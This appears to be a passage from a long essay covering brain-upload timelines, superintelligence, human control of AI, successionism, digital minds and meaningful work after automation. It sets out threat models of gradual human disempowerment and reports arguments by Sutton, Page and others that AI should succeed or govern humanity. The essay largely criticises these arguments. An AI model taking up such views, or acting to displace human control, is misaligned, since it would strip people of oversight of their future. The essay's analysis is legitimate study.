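| 10% | 2048 |
| 50% | 2082 |

Software has already greatly reduced the human labour of checking images of neurons, but the physical steps are harder to speed up. With LICONN, a form of expansion microscopy, researchers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain. Optics 56 times faster exist, but their images are not yet sharp enough. If engineers could make them work with LICONN, about 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year.

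That would be a matter of money and factories, but some steps have to happen in sequence. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can study the rules by which their synapses change. Researchers would then need to test those rules by emulating mice before they destroyed a human brain to scan it. With unlimited money and no failures, these steps might take six months, but more than a year is more likely. A superintelligence that made uploading a priority might therefore achieve it within a few years. Nobody has tested this, and scientists report that AI has lengthened their queue of untested hypotheses, which is some reason to expect delays.

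Faster neuroscience would bring uploading sooner, but still after superintelligence, because the AI that did the research would have to exist first. Uploads could come before superintelligence only if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it.

### The case for building uploads first

Some people who worry about superintelligence have hoped that uploads could make it safer. Copies of trusted people might check AI's work or do safety research around the clock. More ambitiously, engineers might improve an upload step by step until it became a superintelligence that kept the human values it started with.

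Cost is also a serious obstacle. Suppose better software let an upload run at natural speed on 20,000 chips, far fewer than the Fudan University simulation would have needed. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, the upload would cost $40,000 an hour to run. If the same chips ran it five times faster than a brain, an hour of its thinking would still cost $8,000, while a living expert might charge $200. Going much faster would be difficult because the chips have to exchange signals for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time.

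An upload might also be less trustworthy than the person it came from. Slight errors in the rules for how its synapses change could alter its moods and judgement, much as a drug does. Even a perfect copy would wake up as software, perhaps with enormous power, and nobody can know how a decent person would behave in that position.

Uploads would therefore matter most if the world agreed to pause AI development and the pause lasted long enough to build them. If the agreement had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month and the uploads took 12 months, the probability of it lasting long enough would be (11/12)¹², or about 35 per cent. Finishing a month sooner would raise this to 38 per cent. Money spent on emulation today might not save even that month, since the AI available during the pause could quickly redo much of the preparation.

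### The case that emulation research does harm

A harsher argument is that trying to build uploads increases the danger from AI. Before researchers complete an emulation, they will learn how parts of the brain learn and reason, and AI companies could use each discovery immediately. Most of the benefit would come only from a complete emulation. A partial one would offer little safety, because it might copy a brain's abilities without its values. Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in the data with trained neural networks, which could make the emulation more capable but less human.

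The concern that brain emulation research could speed up AI was stronger when AI seemed to need new ideas from the brain. Companies have since made rapid progress mostly without them. Emulation research is unlikely to bring superintelligence forward by much, since it probably receives tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. The risk also differs between projects. A wiring diagram reveals less about how brains learn than experiments on how synapses change do, although an upload would need both.

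A pause would strengthen both arguments, because uploads would be most useful then and leaked brain research would be most dangerous. The pause would probably work by limiting the computing power available for training AI. The human brain learns on about 20 watts, so a learning method copied from it could help someone break the agreement with far fewer chips.

The case for racing to build uploads before superintelligence now looks weak because uploads are very unlikely to come first. The evidence that current emulation research does serious harm is also weak. This research can still be worth funding for what it teaches about brain disease, or for people who hope to be revived, and neither purpose requires uploads to arrive before superintelligence.

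### What expert opinion is worth here

Experts on uploading have not had the daily feedback that weather forecasters get, because nobody has ever emulated an animal. The few bold predictions about uploading have been inaccurate. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that researchers could build an artificial human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, a European programme he helped to found, ended in 2023 without building one.

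Forecasts of AI have a slightly better basis because forecasters can check some of the early steps. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted for 2025. By July 2026 they had raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. They had overestimated the speed of progress, but were much closer than anyone who expected little change.

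In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Three months later, they moved those dates much earlier because of METR's estimate. The change was reasonable if the estimate is good, but a forecast that depends so much on one new figure could easily move back. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same AI milestone in different ways can shift the median forecast by 10 to 15 years.

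The choice of expert can matter even more. In Caviola and Saad's survey, researchers who study digital minds gave a median chance of about 50 per cent that one would exist by 2040, while professional forecasters gave 15 per cent. The forecasters' median could easily have been different, since there were only seven of them, but they had less reason than the specialists to believe in the subject.

Expertise helps most with questions close to what scientists already study. Seven in ten neuroscientists say that memory lies mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, a view based on decades of experiments. Their date of 2125 for a human upload is a guess about future budgets, tools and AI as well as about brains. Even on whether a preserved brain would keep its memories, the respondents who rated themselves most expert on memory gave much the same estimates as everyone else, so present knowledge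 evidently does not settle the question.

A better survey would ask neuroscientists for two dates for uploading, one if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and one if it does not arrive this century. It would also ask when someone will first read a learned memory from a preserved fly's brain. That could happen soon enough to show which respondents' uploading estimates deserve more weight.

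## Arguments about human control and digital successors

If superintelligence arrives decades before uploads, as most forecasts imply, ordinary biological people will have to decide how much control to give it. They could lose control over their own choices, as some chatbot users already do when they let an AI settle a personal question. They could lose influence over institutions if governments and companies no longer had to respond to them. Or humanity as a whole could lose control of the future.

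Any of these can happen without the others. The subjects of a kindly king choose their own jobs and friends, and a human still decides the country's future, but the subjects have no influence over the government. A woman who always votes as her AI recommends has as much influence as any other voter, but she no longer makes the choice. If a few people used AI to rule everyone else, humans would still decide the future, but almost nobody would have a say in it.

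### How people could lose influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI ever turned against its owner. In its account, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Institutions also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay because employers need their work. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law by choice. These needs gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

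AI could weaken each of them. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $90 billion of it from taxes on wages. If it lets schools decay and wages fall by a fifth, it loses $18 billion, or 18 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose AI companies have taken over most work and pay $990 billion in tax, while taxes on wages bring in $10 billion. The same fall in wages would cost the government $2 billion, or 0.2 per cent of its revenue, so it could easily afford better schools but would have much less financial reason to provide them.

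Some countries, such as oil exporters, already live on income that depends little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Their governments can ignore most citizens more easily and use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which shows that good institutions can survive a change in the source of a country's income. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, and a government that used AI for this work might not need them.

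Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government with AI weapons and surveillance would need far fewer people who could refuse, and it might stop a protest before it began. Software could also replace the officials and judges who now use discretion in applying the law. If AI wrote the laws too, they might become too complicated for anyone to challenge without AI's help.

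Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideologies have needed living people to spread them, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

It may be difficult to use one institution to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, it would gain power over the people it pays just as it stopped needing their taxes. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades. A country that kept people in charge might fall behind rivals that did not.

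In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. Nobody knows how likely either outcome is. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, guesses that there is about a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out as a result.

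The argument explains incentives well but gives no timetable. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people who expected AI to sideline humanity would have predicted much higher unemployment by now, given what AI can already do. The absence of such unemployment is fair evidence against the fastest scenarios, but weaker evidence about later decades, because wages in Korinek and Suh's models rise before they collapse.

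### Property, votes and AI representatives

People might keep their influence by owning the machines, but their share of capital would shrink if businesses run by AI systems for themselves grew faster. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all capital and spend part of their returns, so that their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The AI-run businesses own the other 10 per cent, reinvest everything and grow by 20 per cent a year. After 20 years, people are 2.7 times as rich, but their share of capital has fallen to 38 per cent.

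Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable, but they depended on the state to keep enforcing their property rights. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have warned that people who lose out to AI might be too weak to get their own property rights enforced.

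Voters could also forbid AI to own property, require human approval for important decisions, or tax AI companies to pay for human work. Governments still need their citizens, so citizens can still demand such rules. But these rules would sacrifice some of what AI could produce. The larger the loss, the more a company gains by evading the rules and a country gains by dropping them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think they would need international agreement to work. If so, governments should negotiate that agreement while their citizens still have leverage.

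Another idea, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest themselves, is to give people AI representatives. A good one could read every proposed law overnight, find any clauses that would hurt its user and bargain with other people's representatives. This would help when laws are too complicated for people to follow. It would do much less for people's bargaining power, because even an excellent representative cannot win much for someone whom nobody needs. The representatives would also have to be about equally good, or the people with the best ones would win most of the arguments.

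### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Much of the argument concerned Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees hold this view.

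Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

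Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day. According to Castro, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he opposes AI that governs society but often favours AI that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will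 to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Commentators disagreed about how to take the reply. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit.

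Amodei's distinction is real, but an AI that does enough of a government's tasks can end up governing. Suppose an AI forecasts the economy, drafts the budget and answers the finance minister's questions about it. The minister still signs the budget, but if she can't tell a good one from a bad one, the AI has largely decided it. Amodei's rivals face the same problem, since their companies also sell AI that does more and more of the work. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Mowshowitz thinks every plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence is either unstable or worse than handing over control, and that the only good alternative is not to build it.

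Some people openly defend handing control to AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what was good for them. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this and asks how most of humanity would consent. A mistake might also be permanent, because unless a superintelligence with full control allowed it, people could not remove it the way voters remove a bad government.

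### Successionism and its critics

Supporters of handing control to AI want people to survive in its care. Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI or digital minds to take humanity's place. Transhumanists want people alive now to continue in enhanced form.

| View | People alive today | Who decides the future |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Live on, much enhanced | Enhanced people |
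| Handover | Live on in AI's care | AI |
| Successionism | May die out | AI or digital minds |

Moravec has defended both transhumanism and succession. The brain operation he imagined was transhumanist, since he expected the patient to wake up in a new body. In his later book *Robot* (1999), he called intelligent machines humanity's progeny and wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected people to enjoy a comfortable retirement first, funded by taxes on robot-run companies.

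Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, said in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should not resist succession, "but embrace and prepare for it". Torres (2026) writes in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Teslo quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis's claim that "man evolved to mine the silicon", but does not think many people agree with it.

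One argument for succession is that digital minds could be wiser, happier and far more numerous than people, so a world full of them would contain more of what matters. The argument works only if they are conscious. If they are not, the future might be what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children", full of wonders that nobody experiences. If they are, the argument is a reason to create them, but not in itself a reason to get rid of people. Similarly, a family that would enjoy a house more than its owners do has no right to evict them. Someone who cares only about total happiness might let the family have the house, but most people would see that as a problem with caring only about total happiness.

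Sutton's main argument is that succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. The first point is weakened by the fact that countries can cooperate without a common government. In 1987, they agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals were worth much less than AI. The last point is doubtful for small differences in intelligence, since the cleverest people rarely run countries, but much more plausible for a gap like that between humans and chimpanzees. Even if Sutton is right on every point, he has shown only that succession will happen. People could still have good reasons to delay it, as they do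 with death.

Believing that succession is inevitable may also make it more likely, because people who expect to lose control have less reason to defend it. The Harvard Crimson quotes Ball as saying that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will displace people. He thinks people accept this displacement because they believe it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

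Moravec and Sutton also compare AI to humanity's children. Parents accept that their children will outlive and may surpass them, and today's AI is trained mostly on human writing. An upload would have an even better claim to be a descendant, because it would start with a particular person's memories and character. But parents do not usually have to die early to make room for their children. Children also inherit human nature, so they tend to care about many of the same things as their parents. Engineers have to build that concern into AI, and they cannot yet be sure they have succeeded.

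Torres, a philosopher, objects that successors would replace the human condition instead of improving it, whether or not most people wanted this. Torres makes the same objection to uploading, because digital posthumans would be a new species. The objection to uploading depends on whether an upload is the same person as the original. Someone who survives as an upload may have changed species but has not been replaced. If uploads are different people, transhumanists who persuaded everyone to upload would unintentionally replace humanity with digital successors.

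Successionists can answer that favouring humans is a prejudice, like favouring one race. Page reportedly called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans. The charge is fair against anyone who would ignore a conscious machine's suffering. But people can take a digital mind's interests seriously without being obliged to give it control of the planet. A being that claimed to be morally better than humans would also presumably seek their consent before replacing them.

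### One voter copied a million times

Digital minds might also live alongside people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out that many moral rules and institutions rely on facts about humans, such as their slow reproduction, that need not be true of software.

Suppose 10 million people plan to vote in an election, and candidate A leads candidate B by 5.2 million votes to 4.8 million. One of B's supporters is an upload. In the week before the election, she makes a million copies of herself. They all remember supporting B, so they vote for B, who wins by 5.8 million votes to 5.2 million. Each copy needs to run only long enough to vote. If that takes a minute and running an upload costs $40,000 an hour, the million copies cost about $670 million, far less than the campaigns spend on an American presidential election. A hundred machines could run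 all the copies in a week.

If a country lets everyone copy themselves freely, counts each copy as a person and gives every person an equal vote, someone could gain a million votes by making a million copies of herself. The country could prevent this by making the copies share the original's vote, so that each has about a millionth of one. But a copy who then lived her own life for 40 years would still have almost no vote, because of something her original did.

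Copies of uploaded people could have to wait 18 years to vote, as babies do. The law would have to count calendar years, since an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience 18 years in less than a week. Even then, a political party could start copying its supporters 18 years before an election. Limiting the number of copies would work better, but inspectors would have to find secret copies on any computer in the world. Letting only biological humans vote would be simplest, though it would take the vote away from someone who had uploaded because she was dying. Under any rule that lets uploads vote, whoever stores their files could try to edit their opinions.

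Copying strains shared resources in the same way. If a government pays each of its 10 million people $10,000 a year, the million copies raise the annual cost from $100 billion to $110 billion. If the copies then doubled in number every month, they would outnumber the people within four months.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They might be cheaper to run, think faster or feel greater pleasure. Suppose $10,000 could support either one person or 1,000 digital minds for a year, with each digital mind as happy as the person. Someone who wanted only to maximise total happiness would give all the resources to the digital minds, even if people starved as a result.

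Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of the resources and people get 0.01 per cent. This would give someone who counts only happiness nearly everything they wanted. Humans could also do very well, because digital minds might make the economy much larger. If it grew a millionfold, the human share would be 100 times the size of today's whole economy. So even if digital minds matter far more in total than people do, people would not have to disappear. But the compromise would last only as long as someone enforced it, and people with 0.01 per cent of the resources probably could not enforce it themselves.

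### Enhancing only some people

Humans might stay in charge if some became much more capable. Mills reports that Musk expects people to be "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence and backs technology to amplify the brain. Someone who could follow a superintelligence's reasoning might catch mistakes or deception that nobody else would notice. No implant has yet made anyone think faster, so the most powerful enhancement available now is access to better AI. That access is already unequal, since AI companies use unreleased models internally.

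If a company enhanced 100 people enough to supervise a superintelligence, humans would still decide the future in one sense. But everyone else would have to trust those 100, because no ordinary official or journalist could check their work. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues applies here too, because rulers whose machines do all the work don't need other people's labour or taxes, whether those rulers are AI systems or enhanced humans. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar danger, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very bad.

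Torres expects the very rich to reserve uploading for themselves. Hanson's economics suggests that at least skilled workers would be uploaded too, because employers would want as many copies of a good lawyer as they could profitably run. But a lawyer running on her employer's computer would have very little power, even if uploading cost her nothing, so owning the hardware would matter more than being uploaded.

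Ball hopes that AI will expand what people in general can do. Enhancement might spread to most people, as reading did, but that took centuries, and an enhanced minority could meanwhile use its lead to write rules in its own favor. Enhancement would help human control most if many people got it at about the same time and worked for institutions that check one another, such as courts, newspapers and rival parties.

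Altman has proposed a limit on superintelligence that would rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow", according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). If regulators measured the capabilities of the most enhanced people, the limit could soon allow AI that nobody else could check. If they measured what an ordinary auditor could check, more people would keep some control, but the limit would rise slowly and AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby against that standard.

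## Meaningful work when machines can do the tasks

People could keep control of AI and live well on what it produces, yet find that nobody needs anything they can do. Suppose a machine starts making better bread than the village baker, at almost no cost, and the state pays her as much as she used to earn. She has lost no income, so anything she misses about the job must be something other than the money.

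| What the job gave her | Does it depend on anyone needing the bread? |
|---|---|
| Achievement | Partly. A perfect loaf is still hard to make, but it matters less |
| Contribution | Yes, unless people want bread that she made |
| Skill | No, though she has less reason to practise |
| Structure | No, but nobody is waiting at seven if she sleeps in |
| Status | That depends on what the village admires |
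| Company | No, but the shop brought people to her |

Of the things that make work meaningful, contribution is the most vulnerable to automation, because a hobby or a club can supply most of the others. People can still contribute where it matters who does the work as well as what they produce. For example, someone who wants a friend to bake his wedding cake will not be satisfied with a better cake from a machine.

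Psychologists disagree about which losses make unemployment harmful. Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues summarise two theories in *A shorter working week for everyone*. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist, held that unemployed people suffer because they lose the structured time, social contact, shared purpose, identity and activity that a job supplies. David Fryer replied that they also suffer because they lose control over their lives. A secure income should prevent much of the harm if Fryer is right, but if Jahoda is right, unemployed people would also need another source of the things their jobs supplied.

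### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020) that automation can make work less meaningful even for people who keep their jobs. They follow the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks a life is meaningful if a person is passionate about activities that are also valuable from a wider point of view. In their view, achievement is a large part of a meaningful life. How great an achievement is depends on how valuable the result is, how much it came from the person's own efforts rather than luck, how much effort and time it took, and how freely they chose it.

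If the bakery keeps the baker on to repair the machine, her work is like that of a musician's road crew, which makes the concert possible but is not part of the performance. If software tells her what to do at each step, she loses the chance to use her judgement, as warehouse workers do when an algorithm plans their routes. She keeps more of what made her work meaningful if she designs the breads and the machine makes them. But few workers get such jobs, and software may learn to design bread too. Danaher and Nyholm point out that the programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not find its winning moves themselves. The three computer scientists who checked and simplified an AI's ideas about spanning trees did not come up with those ideas either.

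One objection is that automation may demand more effort elsewhere. Uber drivers no longer have to search for passengers, but they may drive longer hours to earn a living. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra effort adds little to an achievement if it is arbitrary or goes into a less valuable task. This reply is convincing for the driver, but less so for a scientist who uses AI to attempt a problem she could not have approached alone.

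*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter 2024) separates a weak claim, that some achievements will disappear, from a strong claim, that opportunities for achievement will shrink overall. Danaher and Nyholm make a good case for the weak claim. The strong claim depends on how many new achievements AI makes possible and how many people can share in them, and examples of particular jobs cannot settle either question. Daniel Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens achievement at work but thinks the idea of a "gap" rests on ambiguities. For example, one worker's loss of achievement need not leave a gap in credit if the people who built the machine deserve some of that credit.

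### Games and virtual worlds

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. He worries more about machines taking over the rest of life. They could stop people from achieving things, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention, manipulate them, and leave them as passive recipients of well-being.

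Danaher considers two responses to the loss of useful work. In a "cyborg utopia", people join themselves to machines to stay useful. He defends this idea at length but decides that its practical and ethical risks make it less attractive than it looks. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people stop trying to be useful and pursue games and other activities in worlds that technology sustains. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but that would not be golf, and getting it there with a club takes real skill.

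Danaher and Nyholm's account of achievement partly supports this. They count Lee's 18 world titles as achievements, although they consider the victories neither good nor bad for the world. But they say that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. If the baker kneads dough by hand beside an idle machine, she could be like the golfer, or like someone who runs a marathon in heavy boots. Which one she resembles plausibly depends on whether other people share the activity. Golf has agreed rules, rivals and a history that make its difficulties worth mastering, and competitive baking could have them too.

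Games are a poorer substitute for contribution. Danaher could say that players matter to one another, as a goalkeeper matters to a football team, but the team needs a goalkeeper only because it has chosen to play. Being needed in this way will satisfy people who want to be needed by someone, but not those who want to do something that would matter even if nobody had chosen to play. People who retreat into games may also lose what influence they have over whoever runs the machines.

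### When no effort has a practical purpose

Danaher's players would still have practical reasons to exercise or study. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world where people lack even those reasons, because nobody's effort is needed for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between "shallow redundancy", when machines do all paid work, and "deep redundancy", when people also lose the practical reasons for everything else they do.

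| Activity | With no paid work | In Bostrom's world |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Still keeps people fit | Tiny robots condition the body during sleep |
| Study | Still the way to learn | AI writes knowledge into the brain |
| Raising a child | Still needs parents | An AI nanny does it better |

Bostrom thinks the shallow problem could be solved by a "leisure culture", in which schools and customs prepare people for hobbies, conversation, sport and the arts instead of jobs. The deep problem is harder because, as Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* explains, many activities that people seem to value for their own sake lose their appeal once they stop being useful. For example, someone who would give up running if a pill kept them equally fit runs mostly for their health.

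Bostrom is still optimistic. He expects lives full of pleasure and beauty, and thinks AI could set people challenges that use all their abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". Hammerton notes that such lives would fail the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's test of meaning, which requires a person's actions to produce something of value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton replies that Bostrom offers one plausible theory on which it is enough, but does not defend it against rival theories or show how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

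Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) objects that Bostrom takes the wish for purpose too seriously. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and someone who lived for millions of years would probably come to feel differently about it. This may be true of people born into such a world, but it would be little comfort to those who live through the change, because they would still have the values they grew up with.

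### Would enhanced or uploaded people escape?

Hanson's point about wages also applies to contribution. Even after enhancement, the baker contributes only if her brain adds something the AI lacks, or if people want bread from her in particular.

Enhancement could even diminish a person's achievements. If she can buy a master baker's skill overnight, baking a perfect loaf no longer takes years of practice. She would have to find something that enhanced people also find difficult. She would probably have plenty of options, since there are always harder mathematical problems and more complex games, but AI might be better at these too.

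The problem would be more acute for uploads. An uploaded lawyer with 999 working copies would know that any of them could take over her cases. Her husband might still care which of them came home, so his affection could make her feel irreplaceable in a way that her profession no longer could.

If engineers could edit minds, people might also have their wish to be useful removed. Bostrom expects human nature to become fully malleable, and The Independent reports his view that even leisure becomes redundant once implants can produce satisfaction directly. A baker who no longer wished to be useful would not miss her work, but she might refuse the edit beforehand, just as most parents would refuse a drug that stopped them caring about their children. An edit that increased her enjoyment of music would be easier to accept, because it would add something she values without removing anything else.

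### Marienthal in the 1930s and 2020s

Jahoda's theory grew out of a study of Marienthal, an Austrian factory village where most people lost their jobs in the Great Depression. She published the study in 1933 with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Their team timed people walking down the main street and found that the men walked slowly and stopped often. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, although people had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. The women, who still had households to run, kept busier, which suggests that necessary work can give a day structure even when it is unpaid. But the families had also become very poor, so the study could not separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing money.

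In 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that includes Marienthal. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) grouped 62 of these people into pairs of similar people and chose at random which member of each pair would start first. While the second group was still waiting, the first scored 0.68 and the second 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined Jahoda's benefits with freedom from money worries.

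The clearest improvements were that participants worried less about money and felt more recognised by other people. Structure, shared purpose and social interaction also improved, but so little that chance could explain it. *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Kasy and Lehner's own summary, reports "large improvements" in all of these, which overstates what the trial found. Average income also rose by €392 a month, so the trial again did not separate the effects of work from those of money.

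### Work, cash or neither

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports the best experiment for separating the effects of work from those of pay. It studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. One group got part-time work for eight weeks. About three days a week, they spent around two and a half hours walking around their part of the camp four times and recording what their neighbours were doing. A second group got the same amount of money without the work, and a third got only a small fee for answering surveys.

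Work raised an index of psychological well-being by 0.21 points, while cash raised it by 0.06, an increase that could be due to chance. The share of people with depression was ten percentage points lower among the workers than in the third group. At the end, about seven in ten workers were willing to work another week without pay, and more than half turned down about $2.50 for a short survey in order to do so.

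Hussam and colleagues also looked for the reason.

| Possible reason | Result |
|---|---|
| Feeling valuable to one's family | Higher with work than with cash, mainly among men |
| Standing in the community | Little separate effect |
| Company | A small gain, and only on days off |
| Structure | A calendar of workdays made no difference |
| Relief from boredom | People who had been idler did not gain more |

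These tests are weaker than the main result because the researchers randomised few of the features they compared. Everyone with a job also had some structure, even without a calendar. Still, the results point more towards self-worth than towards routine or company.

The refugees could have organised a similar activity themselves but had not, so having an employer who wanted the work done seems to have mattered. The researchers created the job for the experiment, but the workers had reason to think someone wanted the results. To learn whether work helps as much when workers know it is unnecessary, researchers would have to tell some of them that a camera could do the counting better.

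### How much work is enough?

A few hours of work a week may bring most of the mental health benefit of having a job. Kamerāde and colleagues compared the same people's mental health in and out of work, using a British survey that followed nearly 85,000 people between 2009 and 2018. When unemployed people started working eight hours a week or less, their scores improved by about one point on a 36-point scale. Longer hours generally added little. But men who had been out of the labour force, for example because of illness, did not clearly improve until they worked more than 32 hours a week.

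If this held in a world with little paid work, five people could share one 40-hour job and each get most of the psychological benefit. But the study was not an experiment, and some people may have found work because they were already feeling better. An eight-hour job might also bring less status if everyone knew the government had divided up the work to keep people busy.

### What money can do without a job

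A German trial reported in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to Fryer's theory. It compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. All of them lived alone when the trial began and had below-average incomes. The payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations and sense of purpose by 0.25. Recipients also felt more in control of their lives, slept more and spent more time with friends. Most of the gains remained 18 months after the payments stopped.

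But *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the payments did not change how many recipients had jobs. The trial therefore shows that extra money can help people who mostly keep working, but it cannot show whether money makes up for losing work.

A similar American trial, which paid $1,000 a month for three years, found no lasting improvement in mental health. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that American recipients had less control over the money because they typically shared it with two other people in their household. They also note that Germany has more generous public health insurance and welfare. Either explanation could be right, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, so both still need to be tested in a new trial.

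### Unemployment in a society that prizes jobs

Most of this evidence comes from places where adults are expected to work, which can make unemployment look worse than it would be in a society where few people had jobs. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also unemployed. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed long-term unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. Although they were already out of work, their satisfaction with life rose when they officially became pensioners and had a respectable reason not to have a job.

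Shame cannot explain everything, however. People in Marienthal became listless even though most of the town was out of work. Work also helped the Rohingya refugees, even though joblessness was normal among them and only 11 per cent had worked in the previous month. But old expectations can outlast the jobs. Men in the camp ranked themselves lower in their families when they got cash without work, perhaps because they still thought of themselves as breadwinners. Their grandchildren might not feel this way in a world without jobs.

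The studies could also overstate how good life without work would be. An unemployed person can hope to find a job, and a pensioner can look back on a career. Participants in the cash trials knew the payments would end, so they had good reason to keep up their skills. Nobody has studied a generation that grew up comfortable and expecting never to be needed.

### Go and chess after the machines won

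Games are a clear case of people continuing an activity after machines surpassed them, though Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019. He said that even if he became the best human player, he would no longer be at the top. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that much of people's awe at creativity and originality had disappeared since AI arrived.

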